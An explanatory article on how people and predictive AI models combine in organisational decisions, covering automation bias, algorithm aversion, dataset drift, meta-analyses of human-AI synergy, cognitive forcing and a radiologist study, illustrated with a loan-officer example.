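# Where people and AI combine badly in organisational decisions, and why data-driven systems need continuous review

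## How a model enters an organisation's decisions, and two ways it goes wrong

A predictive model is a formula that analysts fit to past records to turn the facts of a new case into a score. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate. Usually the model supplies a score or a recommendation, an employee decides, and the organisation answers for the result to the customer, the regulator or a court. Organisations work this way because they expect a person and a model together to make fewer mistakes than either would alone.

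Two things commonly go wrong. The employee may rely on the model too much or too little, and the two together then perform worse than they could. Or the conditions that produced the records may change, and a model that passed its tests then becomes less accurate in use, even though no one has changed it.

A lender, for example, might have several years of loan records showing each borrower's income, credit score and loan size, and whether they repaid. Analysts fit a model to these records. The model estimates the probability that each new applicant will default, and the software recommends refusal if that probability is above a cut-off. A loan officer sees the recommendation beside the applicant's file and approves or refuses the loan.

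### Advice, divided work and review

The officer in this example is taking advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) calls this pattern common, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found it in more than 95% of the systems in their review of experiments. In the laboratory, participants usually commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation, and may then change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence in 20 of 22 studies. A workplace may well show the score and the file together, which leaves the lender with no record of what the officer would have decided unaided. When the officer and the model agree, nobody can tell whether the officer followed the advice or reached the same view independently.

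The lender could instead divide the work by letting the model approve the clearest applications and sending the doubtful ones to officers, or by having the model estimate the risk of default and a person check the payslips. In *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) associate some division of labour with better results but warn that the link may not be causal.

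In review after the fact, the model decides, and staff later examine a sample of its decisions or the ones that customers contest. This does not help a wrongly refused applicant at the time, but reviewers who see many files together can find repeated mistakes that an officer would not notice from a single file.

Whether an arrangement works depends on what one compares it with. Human-AI synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Human augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone, though possibly worse than the AI alone. Suppose that an officer working alone judges 70% of applications correctly, the model 80%, and the two together 78%. The officer has gained eight percentage points, while the lender has lost two against simply following the model. (Augmentation without synergy was also the average result in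 the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024.)

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that augmentation is the sensible test where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or where the AI does not align with human values. If the law requires a person to decide, the lender cannot use the model alone, so what matters is whether officers decide better with it than without it. Where the lender is free to choose, synergy is the right test, at least for accuracy. To establish augmentation, the lender must deliberately measure how officers perform without the model, and to establish synergy it must also score the model's raw recommendations.

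### When a human check adds accuracy

The 78% in the example comes from a short calculation. Write *a* for the share of cases in which the AI is right, *k* for the share of its right answers that the person keeps, and *c* for the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Then

accuracy of the pair = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Let the AI be right in 80% of cases, and let the person keep 90% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 applications the officer keeps 72 of the 80 right answers and repairs 6 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 78. The officer has spoiled eight good recommendations in order to mend six bad ones. For the check to add accuracy, the mended cases must outnumber the spoiled ones:

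*c* > *a* × (1 − *k*) / (1 − *a*)

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4, so the officer must correct more than 40% of the model's errors to improve the lender's accuracy.

The threshold rises quickly as the model improves. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the same officer must catch more than 90% of its errors. Once the AI is right in more than about 91% of cases, an officer who rejects one right answer in ten will make the decisions less accurate than the AI's alone, even if they catch every mistake.

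The formula assumes that the decision has only two options, so that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. The second assumption is often false. If correcting an error does four times as much good as overturning a right answer does harm, the threshold in the example drops from 40% to 10%, and an officer who corrects 30% of errors is well worth having.

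A real example comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed 121 lay participants twelve loan applications from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, each with an AI recommendation. They chose the applications so that eight of the recommendations were right. Participants kept 81.6% of the right recommendations and overrode 35.1% of the wrong ones. To match the AI's accuracy, they would have needed to override about 36.8% of the wrong ones, so their decisions were slightly less accurate than the AI's, at 66.1% against 66.7%. The gap is too small to count as evidence of harm, since this was a pilot in which each person saw only four wrong recommendations. No participants decided without the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether its advice helped.

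It does show how much an accuracy figure can conceal. One group also saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each choice. These participants overrode 29.1% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 38.0% in a group that saw only the recommendation, yet they were right almost equally often (65.5% and 65.9%) because they also accepted more of the correct recommendations. Neither difference was statistically significant. The rate of agreement is even less informative. Jakubik and colleagues point out that if an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, their accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, which means reporting *k* and *c*.

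### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. In the formula, automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion lowers *k*.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the loan officer passes a forged payslip because no warning appeared. They make an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, as when the officer refuses a sound applicant whom the model marked as risky. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which attributes both errors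 to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both errors. They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system, and included one harmful drug in each patient's list. The students missed the harmful drug in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and in 8.3% with correct alerts. In other scenarios, the system gave no alert for the harmful drug and a false alert for a safe one. The students then missed the harmful drug in 77.8% of scenarios. They withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. They knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could consult a drug reference. Because every faulty scenario combined a missing alert with a false one, some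 students may have removed the flagged drug and assumed they had fixed the problem, which would raise the 77.8% figure.

In the best-known study of algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans overall. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites this study alongside work on automation bias and suggests that task difficulty and people's knowledge of AI influence whether aversion or automation bias prevails.

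The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. Older research in aviation and task monitoring found that people overlooked what a system failed to flag and acted on its bad advice. Newer studies find similar behaviour in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They also find it in writing, where a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions in the text and those of its author. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

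The experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues describe most fully, had more mixed results than the summary suggests. In it, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports (the researchers had written the suggestions themselves). Half the participants had to supply the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The extra effort made them accept more suggestions, both right and wrong, than the other participants did. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

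Participants' attitudes and the kind of error mattered more. Those who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier let more errors pass and were less accurate than the sceptics. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, so a correction rate measured on easy mistakes will overstate how well the check works.

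It is less certain how far these findings apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts working on tasks that fitted their jobs, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Raees and Papangelis found novices in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. The laboratory figures probably overstate the bias of an experienced loan officer, but nobody has established by how much.

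### Input shift and concept drift

So far the model's accuracy has been a fixed number. It holds only as long as new cases resemble the old ones, and dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now meets. Let *x* stand for what the lender knows about an applicant and *y* for the outcome, repayment or default. The joint distribution of the two splits into a pair of factors:

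P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*)

P(*x*) is the mix of applicants, and P(*y*|*x*) is the chance of each outcome for an applicant of a given kind. Input shift changes P(*x*) but not P(*y*|*x*). Concept drift changes P(*y*|*x*), so applicants of the same kind become more or less likely to have a given outcome.

Suppose the lender has only two kinds of applicant, salaried and self-employed, and for simplicity lends to all of them. The figures are invented.

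| | At the start | After input shift | After concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried: share of applicants | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Salaried: default rate | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Self-employed: share of applicants | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Self-employed: default rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average default rate the model predicts | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Actual default rate | 8% | 12.5% | 12% |

In the case of input shift, a price comparison website has started to send the lender more self-employed customers. Each kind of applicant is as risky as before, so the model's predictions would still hold if they were accurate for every group, but real models seldom are. The old records contained few self-employed borrowers, so the model's estimates for them were already rough, and half the lender's business now depends on those estimates.

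In the concept drift case, a large local employer is in difficulty. Applicants look the same on paper as before, but the salaried ones default twice as often, and the model still predicts a 5% default rate for them. A lender that watched only its total defaults would see nearly the same rise in both cases, but the first calls for more data on self-employed borrowers and the second for refitting the model to recent outcomes.

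A fitted model won't warn of either change, because it is a fixed calculation that turns *x* into a number without using the true outcome. An applicant with a given file gets the same score before and after the employer's troubles, and a prediction of 5% still describes the old records. Input shift can be seen by comparing new applications with old ones. After concept drift, the applications and scores can look the same as before, and only repayments reveal the change. Repayments on a three-year loan may take years to come in. They are also incomplete because, as Jakubik and colleagues note, the true outcome can only be observed for the option that somebody chose, so a lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have paid. Warnings therefore have to come from ongoing monitoring, which means regularly checking that a model in use still performs as expected.

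Until the repayments arrive, the loan officer may be the lender's best source of warning, because officers talk to applicants and may hear of trouble at the factory long before the first default. But officers have also spent months or years finding the model right, and may have come to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the other forty were wrong. On those twelve, even very experienced readers gave the right rating only 45.5% of the time, against 82.3% when the suggestion was correct. All the readers saw the same correct start, so it is unclear how much of the drop it caused. Beck and colleagues gave people either three right or three wrong suggestions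 at the start and found no effect on later checking, but three suggestions are too few to represent a loan officer's years of using a model.

If drift lowers the accuracy of the lender's model from 80% to 70%, an officer who still keeps 90% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones raises accuracy to 72%. This is better than the model alone because the officer now needs to correct only about 23% of the wrong answers to break even. An officer who has come to accept nearly everything, keeping 98% of the right answers and correcting 5% of the wrong ones, raises accuracy to only 70.1%. Human review thus becomes worthwhile just when long experience with a good model has weakened it. A count of overrides will not reveal the problem, since officers rarely override the model either when it is accurate or when they have stopped checking its answers.

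## A hundred experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

The average published experiment had a result much like that of the hypothetical loan officer who scores 70% alone and 78% with a model that would have scored 80% by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for studies from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Their search produced 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments. Many experiments tried several versions of the AI or scored performance in several ways, which gave the researchers 370 comparisons to pool.

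Participants in these experiments classified images, predicted house prices, diagnosed patients and wrote summaries. To put such different results on one scale, the researchers converted each into Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. Suppose it is ten percentage points among loan officers. The pair's *g* is then (78 − 70) / 10, or +0.8, against officers alone and (78 − 80) / 10, or −0.2, against the model. Small samples exaggerate *g*, so a correction reduces it, by about 2% with 20 people in each group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A *g* does not translate directly into accuracy, since the same two-point loss would give −0.4 if the officers' standard deviation were five points.

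The baseline is people alone for augmentation and the better of the two for synergy.

| | Comparisons | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval for synergy | Augmentation (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | +0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 | +0.52 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 | +0.40 |
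| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | +0.74 |

(Where people are better alone, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison. The two figures in that row differ only because the statistical models behind them do, and when the researchers analysed those experiments separately, both came to +0.39.)

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with the AI alone, the pair averaged +0.30, which is not significantly different from zero, so the result does not mean that the pair usually lost to the AI. An organisation can match the better performer only if it knows in advance which one that is.

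The results also vary widely, so a manager can infer very little about a particular system from the average of −0.23 alone. Researchers scored the accuracy of people's decisions in 315 of the comparisons, and in 44% of these the pair beat both the person and the AI.

Creation tasks have open-ended answers, such as a text or an image. Their positive average could be due to chance, since there were only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the work of writing a document or designing an image divides naturally, because part of it needs human knowledge or inspiration and much of it is routine filling-in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

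Average synergy rose from −0.56 in experiments from 2020 to +0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, which the researchers call a potential sign of progress. They found that smaller experiments reported larger augmentation. This can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so the average augmentation of +0.64 may be too high. They found no such pattern for synergy.

### Hotel reviews and birds

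Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more than any other factor the researchers examined. To explain why, they compare two tasks from an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). People judged whether hotel reviews were genuine in one task and identified birds from photographs in the other.

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
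|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The bird and fake-review experiments used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate in both. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject. If both groups kept 90% of the AI's right answers, the bird group must have corrected about 90% of the wrong ones and the review group only about 11%.

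The details of the experiment make the hypothesis less secure. Each group had about 25 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each worker labelled 30 items. The AI was a mock-up that gave the right answer on 22 of them, although the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. They had concentrated its errors in two kinds of item, five of each, and it was right on 40% of one kind and 20% of the other. One group saw only the AI's answers. Another also saw a warning on these ten items, for example that the model was 20% accurate for this type of case.

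The 69% and the 90% both match the results of the group with warnings. Without warnings, the AI's answers did not significantly improve people's accuracy on either task. On two species of woodpecker, people who saw the AI's answers without warnings did significantly worse than people who had no AI. They could tell the birds apart but accepted the wrong label. Being good at the task was therefore not enough for them to know when to distrust the AI, and the gain on birds depended at least partly on someone pointing out where it failed.

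The hotel reviews show the opposite difficulty. A review is either genuine or fake, so reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time. Participants who reversed the AI's answer on all ten flagged reviews and followed it on the other twenty would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. But participants who saw warnings did not do significantly better on the flagged reviews than those who saw none. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that they knew the AI was probably wrong but were unsure whether to overrule it. The warnings helped mostly by making people follow the AI more often on the other twenty reviews, where it was 95% accurate.

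In a third task, classifying satellite images, people alone were right about 90% of the time. They did not improve significantly with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time, with or without warnings. So people who are better than the AI do not always benefit from it, even if they do on average across experiments. The break-even threshold rises with the AI's accuracy, which may explain part of the pattern even if people have no special insight.

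If people cannot tell when to trust the AI, an organisation can decide in advance which tasks each will handle. Only three of the 106 experiments tested this. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model classified the images on which its confidence was higher than the confidence predicted for a person, and passed the rest to people. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the features from which an AI assessed patients, and reached 93%, against 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI and produced slightly worse ones than people who wrote their own. The average effect was +0.22, far from statistically significant, so the evidence for dividing the work in advance is limited to two encouraging examples.

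### Explanations and outcome feedback

Many designers have tried to help people judge an AI's answers by displaying how confident the AI is, or by explaining each answer by highlighting the words or parts of an image that influenced it. Neither made a significant difference in the pooled experiments. Average synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with confidence scores and −0.29 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might do better to study other things.

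An explanation helps people catch errors only if they can use it to check the answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites research in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, even wrong ones. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem oneself. For example, if a model's explanation is that a loan applicant missed two payments last year, a loan officer can quickly verify it. If the explanation is that the model gave weight to "employment pattern", the officer has as much work as before, and perhaps more confidence in the model.

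In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think that the experiments themselves are partly to blame. People learn whom to trust by finding out who was right. The researchers went back to the 74 papers and found that only ten gave outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the right answer after each decision. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback.

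Average synergy was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, but the evidence for a difference was weak. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. Synergy was then clearly negative without feedback, at −0.31, and averaged +0.30 with it. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations become useful when people can learn, over a series of cases, which kinds of explanation accompany right answers.

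This idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48, so the true average could be zero or slightly negative. More importantly, none of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis twelve times, each time adding one of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results did not change. This makes those characteristics less likely to explain the results, but unrecorded ones still could. Berger and colleagues call the results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

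They also explain why their figures could be too low. Most studies report average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before participants could have learned from feedback. In three studies with data on each case, participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely as they went along, but only when the task offered signals they could learn from.

An organisation can easily try outcome feedback, but doing it well is harder. The lender could take a set of closed loans, hide how they ended, and have officers decide each one with the model's recommendation beside the file. After each decision, the officer would see whether the borrower had repaid. An officer could see more outcomes in an afternoon than in years of ordinary work. But closed loans leave out the applicants the lender refused. The loans are also old, and if concept drift has set in since, officers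 would learn to trust a model that is no longer as accurate. Single outcomes can also mislead, because some borrowers with a 5% risk of default will default even though approving them was a sound decision. Berger and colleagues note that people learn better from feedback when it is accurate and prompt than when it is noisy or late.

### Do language models change the result?

Most of the AI in these experiments did one narrow job, such as scoring an image. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce arguments for an answer and respond to questions. This might make them more useful to work with, or it might make their wrong answers more persuasive.

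Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI found nearly the same pattern as before. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of +0.53. Only 171 of those comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed eight unusual experiments. This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone, but the researchers report no such link for performance relative to the better of the two.

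AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this meta-analysis, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. The overall pattern is more credible because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand on an almost entirely different set of studies.

Research on doctors mostly tests augmentation, or whether they do better with AI than without it. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that those with a language model diagnosed more accurately than those without, though the effect was small (*g* = 0.20). This comparison does not show whether the model alone would have done better still.

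Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also compared clinicians with and without a model, but found too few studies to conclude much. The combined result of two studies of diagnostic accuracy was compatible with anything from a large loss to an enormous gain. Two others, which scored diagnosis and management together, showed an improvement of about five percentage points, but the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians saved no time overall. Their documents improved in quality, yet between about 26% and 36% contained factual errors. Some of the studies tested synergy by including a third group in which the model worked alone, and in these the clinician and model together did not always beat the model.

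The results of individual experiments depend a lot on the set-up. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then reconsidered them after reading suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among the less senior physicians and from 59% to 83% among the senior ones. This is augmentation on a task that suits a language model, since few doctors have seen many rare diseases. Looking at every case a second time may also have helped the physicians a little, even without AI.

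*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, again tested augmentation. Compared with physicians without AI, accuracy was five percentage points higher among those who saw a model's standard answer and 2.5 points higher among those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Neither gain was statistically significant, although the format of the advice had a large effect overall.

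In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested for synergy between people and AI. They gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and to more than 420 members of the public. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception in conversations. On the 952 questions used for the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time.

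The researchers first combined the answers without letting people see the model's. For each question, a rule chose the human or the AI answer according to how confident each was. The best version of the rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78%. The actual rule fell far short of that because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

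For the questions on which the model was least confident, other participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 such questions in the test set, people with these suggestions were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model and 28.4% for people alone. The improvement over people alone came from questions the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. As with older systems, people kept many of the AI's right answers but corrected few of its wrong ones.

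The participants were members of the public answering questions that are hard for specialists, and a physicist might well catch errors that they missed. Even so, the people and the model had different strengths. In one set of conversations, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the model was better at noticing technical threats. Combining the two could have produced better results there than either alone, but confidence scores could not identify the cases that should go to a person.

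### Deciding before seeing the advice

An organisation can also change when people see the advice. In cognitive forcing, the software interrupts the habit of accepting recommendations, usually by making people commit to an answer before they see the software's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to name an alternative diagnosis. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the purpose is to make people analyse rather than rely on mental shortcuts.

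*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several forms of cognitive forcing with showing explanations alone. Forcing made people significantly less likely to follow wrong recommendations. It helped most with people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition), who may not be the employees who most need help. People also tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, and the more an interface reduced overreliance, the more likely they were to find it frustrating or cumbersome.

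Forcing does not always work. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog*, 373 participants assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forms of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

Accepting fewer wrong recommendations does not necessarily improve decisions either, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad. If a model is right 80% of the time, and forcing raises the share of its wrong answers that the loan officer corrects from 30% to 40% but lowers the share of its right answers that the officer keeps from 90% to 87%, accuracy falls from 78% to 77.6%. The model is right four times as often as it is wrong, so each percentage point lost on its right answers cancels four gained on its wrong ones.

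This procedure takes longer than working without the model, because an officer must decide every application unaided and then reconsider it. If the lender bought the model to process applications faster, officers will be tempted to enter a quick guess and wait for the recommendation, which defeats the purpose of deciding first.

Using the practice on a random sample of files costs much less and also gives the lender a record of officers' unaided decisions, which it otherwise lacks. With that record and the eventual outcomes, the lender can check whether advice improves officers' decisions and whether officers can still catch errors. This may be a better reason to adopt the practice than any expected rise in accuracy, because laboratory participants usually decide first anyway and still follow plenty of bad advice.

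### From the laboratory to the organisation

All of this evidence is biased towards what is easy to study. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks, procedures and participants researchers choose may not reflect how organisations use AI. Their meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, and the combination may be most valuable on some of those.

Several features of the experiments probably make people look worse than they would at work. Participants are mostly untrained, have little at stake and usually see the same information as the AI, whereas a loan officer may have spoken to the applicant. Hullman and colleagues, cited by Berger and colleagues, argue that in some experiments even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer from what was on the screen. Experiments with radiologists, and with 1,411 professionals who made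 hiring and lending decisions, come closer to real work.

Other features of the experiments probably make people perform better than they would at work. Participants in a half-hour session know they are being tested, and they see errors often. In the bird experiment, the AI was wrong on eight of 30 images. An officer with 50 files to clear by the end of the day, using a model that is wrong on one file in 20, has less reason to look for errors and less energy to find them. Short experiments also cannot show how attention or skill changes over several years, and the AI's accuracy does not decline during them.

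Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy, which gives every mistake the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend weighting errors by how much harm they do when a rare mistake can be disastrous.

The published averages are therefore a poor forecast for any one organisation, but the experiments' design is worth copying. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the first meta-analysis, Vaccaro says that many organisations "may be overestimating the effectiveness of their current systems" and should check whether the combination outperforms people or AI alone. The lender could test people, AI and the two together on a few hundred closed loans, though the result would hold only for loans like those it used to make.

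## Radiologists given AI predictions, and screening that divides the work

Most participants in the pooled experiments were untrained. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) instead studied 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford, using software much like their own. For each possible abnormality, they moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

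Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray by itself, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and estimates the probability of each abnormality from the image alone. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which might let a person improve on a model. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

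In the largest group, 159 radiologists read a different set of 15 patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33, on the staff of a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers see how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed when the AI's prediction was shown. All the participants first looked at 50 example cases with the AI's output and learned how the AI had compared with radiologists in earlier research. In a closing survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

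Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect of having a problem. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital to read every case with its history, and counted an abnormality as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities was above 50%. Accuracy thus means agreement with experts, and if the AI noticed something all five had missed, that would count as an error. The specialists' access to the history also put the AI at a disadvantage. The main results held under several other standards, including one limited to cases where the specialists' average was clearly above or below 50%.

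### No gain from an AI that beat most of the radiologists

The main analysis covers two broad abnormalities, one of the lungs and one of the heart and the centre of the chest. The researchers measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality receives a higher probability than one without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that ideally combining a radiologist's assessment with the AI's prediction would have scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists.

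When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Yet their average accuracy did not significantly improve, so on average the AI produced no augmentation, unlike in the pooled experiments. They also took about 4% longer. The patient's history did help, bringing their probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts.

Gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a probability close to zero, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better where they had been unsure on their own, and worse where they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who weighs evidence correctly will not, on average, do worse by seeing more of it, since they can ignore what is useless. The losses therefore mean the radiologists made mistakes in combining the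 AI's predictions with their own judgement.

### Two errors in combining evidence

The researchers describe these mistakes in terms of odds, the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor:

final odds = prior odds × factor from the radiologist's reading × factor the AI adds

A factor of 4 means the evidence is four times as likely to appear when the abnormality is present as when it is absent.

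Suppose one patient in ten has the abnormality, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow, which multiplies the odds by 4 and makes them 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI starts from the same prior odds and also estimates 31%. If its evidence were wholly independent of the radiologist's, adding it would multiply the odds by 4 again, making them 16 to 9, a probability of 64%.

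But the AI has examined the same X-ray, and its prediction may rest on the same shadow. Suppose that, given what the radiologist already knows, the prediction should multiply the odds by only 1.5. The odds are then 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. A radiologist who says 64% has counted the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this error signal dependence neglect. A loan officer makes the same error if he marks an applicant down for a poor credit score and then again because a model that uses that score rates the applicant as risky.

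The other error is to give the AI's prediction too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. It resembles algorithm aversion but is milder, since the radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction, though not far enough. In the model that best fits their behaviour, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own view a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. The weights are exponents, so a factor of 4 from the AI counts as 4^0.26, or about 1.4.

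In the worked example, the two errors almost cancel by luck. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent but shrinks its factor from 4 to 1.4 arrives at about 39%, very close to the correct 40%. If a hospital trained its radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them about the overlap, their estimates would move from 39% towards 64%.

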